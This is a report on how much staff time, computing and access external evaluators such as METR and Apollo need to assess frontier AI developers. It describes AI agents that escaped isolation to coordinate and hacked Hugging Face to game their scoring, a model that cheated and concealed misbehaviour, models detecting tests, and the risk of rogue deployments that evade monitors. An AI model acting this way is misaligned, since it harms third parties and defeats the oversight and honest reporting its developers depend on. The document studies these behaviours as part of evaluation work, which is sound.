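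Apollo's tests for deception only work if the model believes the situation is real, so they can also stop working without becoming too easy. In November 2026 METR's *Notes* summarised a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought included the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". To build more convincing situations, Apollo needs people who know what ordinary work inside an AI company looks like.

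The November 2026 capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title states that the capabilities it covers "are getting harder to measure", gives some idea of how much staff time this upkeep takes. If each of the eleven contributors spent one month on it, the update took eleven person-months, several times what a short test takes.

METR has to do this work whether it tests one model or twenty. An extra evaluation therefore takes fairly little additional work for an organisation that already has good tests. A new evaluator that wants to test a single developer has to build its own tests or borrow someone else's, so its first evaluation will take by far the most work.

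### The Hugging Face investigation

The main assignment of summer 2026 concerned AI agents behaving in a way that no test of a finished product had been designed to find. In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. Roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

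Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the attack began, and noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. But only about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-deployment evaluation would never have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose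 much earlier in development.

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, and the third, a researcher at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators explain that they had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to give them a much fuller set of transcripts, which are records of what each agent did and wrote.

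| Visit to OpenAI, 2026 | Transcripts available | Limit on tokens (words or parts of words) processed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million |

Three people working for six days comes to 18 working days, a little less than one person-month. This leaves out the time between visits and the time spent writing and agreeing on a text that OpenAI could redact. The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit, so the total would be nearly three person-months if all three had worked on nothing else. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which took up the company's staff time in an already busy month.

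Three people could handle the material only because AI did most of the reading. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300. That is about 400 person-months, probably more than all the evaluators at METR and Apollo could supply in a year. The investigators gave the transcripts to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked as much of the output as they could.

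This was much faster but not very reliable. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large part of the data while making a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The model they used to analyse the attack had also taken part in it. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

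The assignment was narrow, too. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not look at how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also left open how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. A compliance audit would have to assess at least the safeguards and remedies, so the six days of work produced a good account of one incident but only a small part of an audit.

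### The computing bill

The investigators estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of *API credits*, which are prepaid use of a developer's models. That is about $67,000 a day, or $22,000 a day per investigator. A METR employee costs about $3,000 per working day, based on the earlier rough estimate of $800,000 a year. Computing was therefore by far the largest expense of those six days, but METR did not have to pay for it.

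METR reportedly estimated in October 2026 that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. Over 60 days, that would be about $167,000 a day, two and a half times the daily rate of the short investigation.

The limits on use may explain much of the difference. If the investigators' spending rose in line with OpenAI's limits, they spent about $13,000 a day on the first visit and $129,000 a day on the third. A longer study could spend at the higher rate from the start and address questions the short one left out, such as whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. To answer these, investigators would have to run many new experiments, which can use much more computing than reading old transcripts. They would probably also want to repeat some of the AI analysis to catch errors.

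OpenAI supplied all the credits for the investigation free of charge. As in its other assignments, METR refuses payment for such work but accepts credits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. METR describes the free tokens it uses for evaluations, research and engineering as "significant", but gives no total.

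METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits on public models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that this went on for three weeks. METR said it had not noticed because its experiments routinely use large volumes of tokens. Overlooking nearly $30,000 a day suggests that METR's bills would be very large if it paid for everything it used.

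METR could afford the credits for a few short investigations. Each would cost $400,000, as much as employing one person for six months, and 21 of them would cost slightly more than METR spent in all of 2024. One two-month study at $10 million would also exceed that year's spending and use about a seventh of the $71 million that donors committed in 2026. METR would have to choose between investigating incidents at that depth and hiring more people.

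The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, since a company's prices normally include a margin. It would therefore be cheaper for society if developers kept supplying the computing, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to offend it. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

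However, money alone wouldn't have replaced OpenAI's help. The filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from assisting with cyberattacks interfered with the analysis until OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' usage limits. Under the limit set for the first visit, they would have needed up to 20 days to process what they could process in two days on the third visit.

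## Reviewing a whole company: METR's risk assessments of 2025 and 2026

A *company-wide assessment* covers a developer's models, its own use of them and its safeguards over a period, rather than a single release. METR has published one, which covered four companies at once, and has reviewed several of Anthropic's *risk reports*, the company's written arguments about how dangerous its models are. These two exercises are the closest anyone has come to a repeated audit of a frontier developer. Both were slow compared with the pace of releases, and neither mainly checked whether a company had followed its safety framework.

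### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia and SpaceX, the other two companies that have since promised the White House an auditor, did not take part. METR called the exercise a pilot. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

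METR's conclusions cover an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving.

METR also gathered its own evidence. According to its progress report for March to June, it used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended tasks, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It also collected incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions, some of which the companies reported privately. Meanwhile, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring.

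METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from what they had approved. A week before publication, it sent them a draft to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and it made minor edits in response. The public report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

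The companies kept considerable control over the process. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without outsiders knowing. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. But no company could veto the public report, although some had been able to under earlier agreements.

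A company could not quietly withdraw from a compulsory audit. The auditor would probably also have to spend more time arguing over redactions than METR did, since METR admits that how hard it pushed was affected by its need for good relations with the companies.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) names Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as the project's leaders. METR's executive summary gives no headcount or hours, so the staff time here is a guess. If METR's risk assessment workstream had eight people, as estimated earlier from its budget, and they spent between half and all of their time on the pilot from 16 February to 19 May, the work would have taken 12 to 24 person-months, or three to six per company. At about $800,000 per employee per year, that would be $200,000 to $400,000 per company, excluding computing costs.

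The true figure could be higher, because staff from METR's other workstreams built some of the tests, and METR had been planning assessments of this kind since at least November 2025. METR thanked the companies' staff for their "substantial effort" on a process that had no established template. A repeat will have one, so it should need less planning.

### Why METR prefers to review companies

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was not enough to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. After the pilot, it told donors that assessing companies periodically looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release.

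One reason is that some models are never released to the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

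Testing a model also can't show how easily the model could do harm without being caught, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, that depends on the company's security. An agent that inherits an employee's permissions on a poorly monitored system has more opportunity to do harm than the same agent on a well-guarded one.

An evaluator that assessed six developers twice a year would have twelve assignments instead of perhaps 36 pre-deployment evaluations, but it might not save staff time. Six pre-deployment evaluations of one developer, at one to two person-months each, take 6 to 12 person-months a year, and so do two company-wide assessments at three to six person-months each. On these rough figures, the evaluator would save time only if it assessed each company once a year or finished later rounds faster than the pilot.

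METR can choose when to do its assessments, so it could spread the work over the year and avoid crowded months like September 2026. Assessing the companies one after another would make the workload even steadier, but the results would no longer describe the whole industry at one moment. Long gaps between rounds are also risky, because a company could train a model, use it internally for months and replace it before an outsider looked.

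So far METR has continued to evaluate individual releases alongside its company-wide assessment, though the pilot made some later evaluations easier. For example, in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied partly on the Frontier Risk Report for background on trends and on the capabilities of earlier models.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. In May, 80,000 Hours expected it to start within a few months, with whichever companies were willing. METR does not appear to have announced a start or named any participants by early December. Its staff have had plenty of other work; Wijk and Cotra, for example, spent part of July and August investigating the Hugging Face attack. If the second round slips into 2027, METR will have run about one round a year.

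### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has repeated its work for Anthropic more often, publishing five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. These covered four of the company's reports in whole or in part. The first two reports dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The later two covered several dangers, and METR reviewed them by section.

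| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Delay | What METR reviewed | Limits METR stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | None, but 69 days after METR received the draft | Whole report | Interviewed only one employee; could not directly verify estimates of training compute |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days | Whole report | Would have been less confident if the model had not been public for weeks |
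| Risk report, 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 days | Automated research and development (R&D) | Lacked expertise in some fields, including cybersecurity; Anthropic could veto publication |
| Risk report, 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report; Anthropic could veto publication |
| Risk report, 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days | Automated R&D | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

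The pilot report and its review appeared together only because Anthropic waited to publish. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the report as practice for obligations that the company's framework might later impose. They assessed the risk as of early summer 2025, so both documents came out months after the period they covered.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how METR used the 69 days. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. METR then wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies,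 though a single interview is weak evidence.

The written questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for showing bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. A reviewer who had seen only the finished report could not have prompted those corrections.

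The March review took the least time. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. One concern was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests.

For the May review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the dates of each step:

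| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shares non-public evidence with a small METR team |
| 25 March | METR sends a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft review |
| 27 April | METR sends two versions of the review, one of which allows for changes Anthropic plans to make |
| 8 May | METR publishes |

METR had its draft list of objections after 19 days. Drafting, correspondence and Anthropic's check before publication took another 44 days. Extra staff might have shortened the first stage, but they could have done little to shorten the time Anthropic needed to read and respond.

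The disagreement was about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on their opinions because most of its tests of whether the model could work independently were already saturated. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%. Five employees first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

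METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment partly on its own tests and partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. The delay made the reviewers' job easier. METR wrote that without such outside evidence, it would probably have requested much more information. A prompt review could therefore take more work than a late one, but it would be more useful, because evidence from months of safe use arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk.

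METR doesn't say how many hours these reviews took. The 20 October review had three contributors and covered a section of more than 65 pages. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. If each contributor spent two weeks on it, it took about one and a half person-months. The longer reviews, which included questions and interviews, may have taken two or three person-months.

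### Newer models by the time of each review

While METR was reviewing these reports, Anthropic kept building and releasing models.

| Review | Main models in Anthropic's report | Newer Claude models by then |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| 12 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Probably none that was more capable |
| 8 May 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, and by mid-May at the latest Opus 4.7 |
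| 20 October 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| 5 November 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | The same three, with Mythos 5.2 following four days later |

Some newer models matter more than others. Haiku is Anthropic's smaller line, and METR expected its October 2025 conclusion to hold for other models within the report's stated scope. But in May 2026 METR said its conclusion did not apply to Mythos Preview, so the review offered little to anyone worried about Anthropic's strongest model that spring.

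The delay is longer when measured from the end of the period that the evidence covers. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date.

Reviewers can avoid some of this delay if they don't have to wait for a finished report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a team with much deeper access to the company, appeared on the same day as the November review. It included an early version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had not yet released, under the name "Model 3 Early".

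A late opinion on risk loses more of its value than a late compliance audit, because by then people are using different models. A backward-looking audit, such as the yearly one in Illinois, can still be useful months later by exposing a broken promise.

### How much of this checked compliance

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed risk by examining what agents could do and whether anyone would stop them. It did not try to establish whether the four companies had followed their safety frameworks. A company could comply fully with a weak framework and still leave its agents free to start a rogue deployment.

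The reviews of Anthropic's reports were also mainly about risk, since METR was judging whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions. Anthropic had committed to writing sabotage reports for future frontier models and, in a statement quoted by SOFX (2026), announced that it was "delivering on that commitment" for Opus 4.6 with its report of February 2026. A compliance auditor could confirm within minutes that the report existed, whereas METR needed longer to decide whether it was right.

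Some parts of the reviews came close to a compliance check. In 2025 METR asked whether any employee had used Anthropic's whistleblowing process to report a problem with the pilot report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its framework related to sabotage risks or safeguards. METR's question was a proper audit question, but METR describes only the company's answer, not an inspection of the records.

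The survey in the May review was also one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold in its framework. METR tested the basis for this compliance decision by showing that the survey couldn't support much confidence, but did not rule on whether Anthropic had complied.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold appears to concern whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress.

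According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and listed a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. An auditor with only the public text would have had little reason to question the company's judgement, so access to the private version mattered more here than extra staff would have.

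METR did not review the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, which contained the most obvious material for a compliance audit. The Next Web reported that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, over about eleven months ending in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

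To decide whether any of these incidents broke the framework, an auditor would need the system logs and the version of the framework in force at the time. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons after its previous report.

This would add to the work METR did, and METR is not equipped for all of it. In the May review it wrote that it lacked the relevant expertise in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as another of its evaluators, and SecureBio could presumably judge the biology. Someone would still have to go through the logs, but an experienced auditor and a competent engineer could probably do most of that without METR.

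## Evaluators working inside a developer: METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer host a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. By mid-November, METR had published its first assessment from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo.

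Evaluating from inside a developer takes much more staff time than a short test of one model. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 6.4 person-months, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI could take up to 24. Neither is a compliance audit, although Amodei's proposal includes compliance in an embedded evaluator's duties.

### Why test from the inside

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor, and many risks depend on the company's own practices. METR gave these same two reasons for reviewing whole companies. Apollo's third reason is that models can often detect tests. An evaluator inside the company can examine earlier versions of the model and records of real work, where there is no test to detect.

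Anthropic also says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It argues that embedded evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions without publishing all of it. This only helps if readers trust the evaluators, because readers can't check the unpublished evidence.

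Amodei said the evaluators should verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The first task is a compliance audit, while the last is closer to research, which is what METR and Apollo do best and where both have started.

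### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions of sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

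These terms are better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but still under an older agreement that let Anthropic block it. They expected different terms for later work.

The first product of the deeper access was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 6.4 person-months over eleven weeks. At the earlier rough figure of $800,000 a year per METR employee, the staff cost about $430,000. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

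Nine of the eleven weeks fell before the October announcement, so METR did most of this work before the public knew of the arrangement. The number of people with access is a poor measure of effort, because multiplying six people by eleven weeks gives about 15 person-months, more than twice the real figure. If the same six people did all the work, each spent a little over two days a week on it.

METR used the time to interview about fifteen Anthropic employees and examine internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR had managed one interview in 69 days. The evaluators also saw performance data for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

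METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

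More staff probably wouldn't have narrowed these ranges much. According to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Those researchers work at Anthropic all year, so the uncertainty seems to come more from the difficulty of the question than from having only eleven weeks.

The public can't judge the evidence for itself, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

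Many readers have relied on the result anyway. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted from its opening line that the estimate covers well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. These readers are relying heavily on the work of two and a half people, and no other outsider has seen most of the evidence.

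During the same eleven weeks, METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. Because of the larger assessment, it had the private version of that report and extensive other data. The best argument for embedding as a way of saving work is probably that evaluators who already know the company's data and staff can produce a further report with less work than a new team. If METR split its effort evenly between the two documents, each took about three person-months, roughly what one of its longer reviews may have taken from the outside.

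### Apollo at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Apollo's project is the largest whose staffing is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of the company's people would work within OpenAI for four months. The pilot had no results by early December. If it began on the day it was announced, it will run until the middle of March 2027.

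Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models try to *subvert* their developers, meaning to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling the models or their successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely, and the pilot covers the same four. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of evidence that would count against each claim.

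| Claim the developer must support | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A stage of training in which models scored better by deceiving their overseers |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A realistic test in which the model disables a monitor |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | A single genuine attempt in the company's logs |
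| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | A model that schemes without any sign of it in its written reasoning |

An outsider with a finished model and a few days could test only the second claim properly, and could begin to test the fourth. Testing the first requires training records, and testing the third requires logs of what models did inside the company.

For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved during training), relevant training data, test results, and records of training changes. It also agreed to provide access to monitoring systems, the behaviour they flagged, and researchers who can explain it. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one covering the other three claims.

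Six people working for four months comes to at most 24 person-months inside OpenAI. The announcement reads as though the team will work full time, but holidays will reduce the total slightly. The total would be 12 person-months if they work half time, or about 10 if they give the same share of their time as METR's six apparently did. Any writing or correspondence after the four months would be extra. At METR's cost per employee, 24 person-months would cost $1.6 million, though Apollo's costs may well be lower.

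The pilot is a large commitment for Apollo. If five to ten of its staff are available for evaluation, as estimated earlier, they can supply 20 to 40 person-months in four months. A full-time team of six would use 24 person-months, or 60% to 120% of that capacity. Apollo may draw on its other researchers or hire new ones, but unless it grows quickly, it will have fewer people for short tests of other developers' models until spring.

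Apollo already knows some of the limits on its access, which it described as "scoped". OpenAI, alone or with Apollo, will select most of the material it promised to provide. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Interviews are often the quickest way to learn that something went wrong, but without OpenAI's attestation, Apollo would have to find the same information again in documents before publishing it, which takes more staff time.

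In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The nonprofit Transluce likewise writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction is a serious gap, since studying unreleased models is one of the main reasons for working inside a developer.

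Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment and will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a sensible way to ensure that someone outside management reads them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

METR's first planned assessment at OpenAI would instead examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR would choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. So the four agreements provide less public auditing than one might expect, and none covers OpenAI's compliance with its whole safety framework.

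Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo's October post adds that access has to be persistent as well as deep. A four-month pilot can't provide persistent access, because OpenAI will keep training models after the team leaves. Keeping six people at OpenAI all year would take 72 person-months, which is more than the low estimate of Apollo's yearly evaluation capacity and 60% of the high one.

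### Six people in a company of thousands

A month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because METR was too small. Gyges thought that only a tiny fraction of METR's roughly 35 employees worked directly on model evaluations. Anthropic employs thousands of people and has millions of users. In Gyges's view, METR couldn't even record what such a company was doing, let alone check it.

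Six people can't watch a company of thousands. The best answer to this problem is Apollo's proposal that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. The evaluators' workload then depends on how many claims there are and how hard each is to test, and much less on how many people the company employs.

Statistics supports this up to a point. If an evaluator draws 3,000 transcripts at random from a developer's internal use and finds no subversion, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1% (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size). The result is practically the same whether the developer has a million transcripts or a billion, so a bigger developer doesn't need a bigger sample.

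The July attack on Hugging Face shows that checking a random sample of transcripts can work well for catching common misbehaviour. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. If OpenAI was running 30,000 agents in all, that was one in 25, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from those agents. One person could check 100 transcripts with AI help, if they knew what to look for and the AI didn't miss it.

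Sampling works badly for rare events, however. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean nearly 10,000 attempts in ten million transcripts, and one successful attempt could be enough for a disaster. Apollo's third claim is that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and no sample can prove that. To come close to proving it, the evaluators would have to search all the logs automatically, investigate the results, and know how often the search misses real cases. This takes more computing and better tools, but not necessarily many more people.

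The evaluator also has to choose the sample. If the developer chooses the transcripts, the calculation no longer applies, however many there are. OpenAI's plan to let METR set its own priorities within one training run is therefore more useful than a larger set of files chosen by OpenAI. Even then, a small team has to trust that the logs are complete or take time to check.

Gyges's objection is stronger for the other duties on Amodei's list. Evaluators can't report incidents they don't hear about, and six part-time visitors will miss most of what happens in a large company unless employees or monitoring systems alert them. Checking commitments in general is also open-ended, because a framework contains many promises and different teams keep them. A small group could check a few promises each quarter, chosen without warning, which would give the company a reason to keep all of them. But the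 group could not conclude from those checks that the company had complied with the whole framework.

Amodei pointed to supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners. Examiners rely on sampling. They read a selection of loan files, test the bank's controls and question its managers, and nobody expects them to follow every payment. The comparison answers Gyges in this respect, because it shows that a supervisor can be useful without matching the bank's headcount, but it doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour.

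A team of bank examiners can cover more of a bank than a METR team of the same size can cover of an AI company, though, at least until AI evaluation has standard methods. A bank keeps its books under common accounting rules, files regular reports in a standard form, and has internal auditors and an outside accounting firm. Examiners can build on all of that, while METR has to work out what to measure as well as measure it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, made a related point in October, when she said that inconsistent methods make the results of AI evaluations hard to compare.

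The larger difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't send them home for asking unwelcome questions. Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this. Bank regulators can also order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish. Gyges exaggerates in writing that regulators will send bank employees to prison, since regulators would have to refer a crime to prosecutors.

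Being able to publish gives METR some protection. It can tell the public what it concluded and whether redactions affected its account, whereas bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential. A company that ended METR's access after a critical report would also face questions about why. This protection is weaker than a legal right of entry, and it depends on people paying attention.

Gyges criticizes METR's staffing but considers its social ties to Anthropic's staff the most serious problem. Gyges also objects to the free tokens and to funders with links to the company. Hiring fifty more people from the same circles would address the concern about staffing but worsen the one about independence.

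### The cost of keeping secrets

An evaluator with deep access has to protect what it learns, and much of the cost of doing so is the same for one assignment as for ten. METR sorts company data into four categories. The most sensitive category includes how a developer designs and trains its models, when it will release them, and what has gone wrong internally. A leak could hurt the developer and would probably end METR's access to every other company as well.

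METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which company they mean. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes, and they use a private copy of METR's software. New staff undergo background and reference checks, then a one-to-one training session with mock questioning. METR also restricts which computers can log in and which programs they can run. It logs activity across most of its systems and has outsiders test its security at least once a year.

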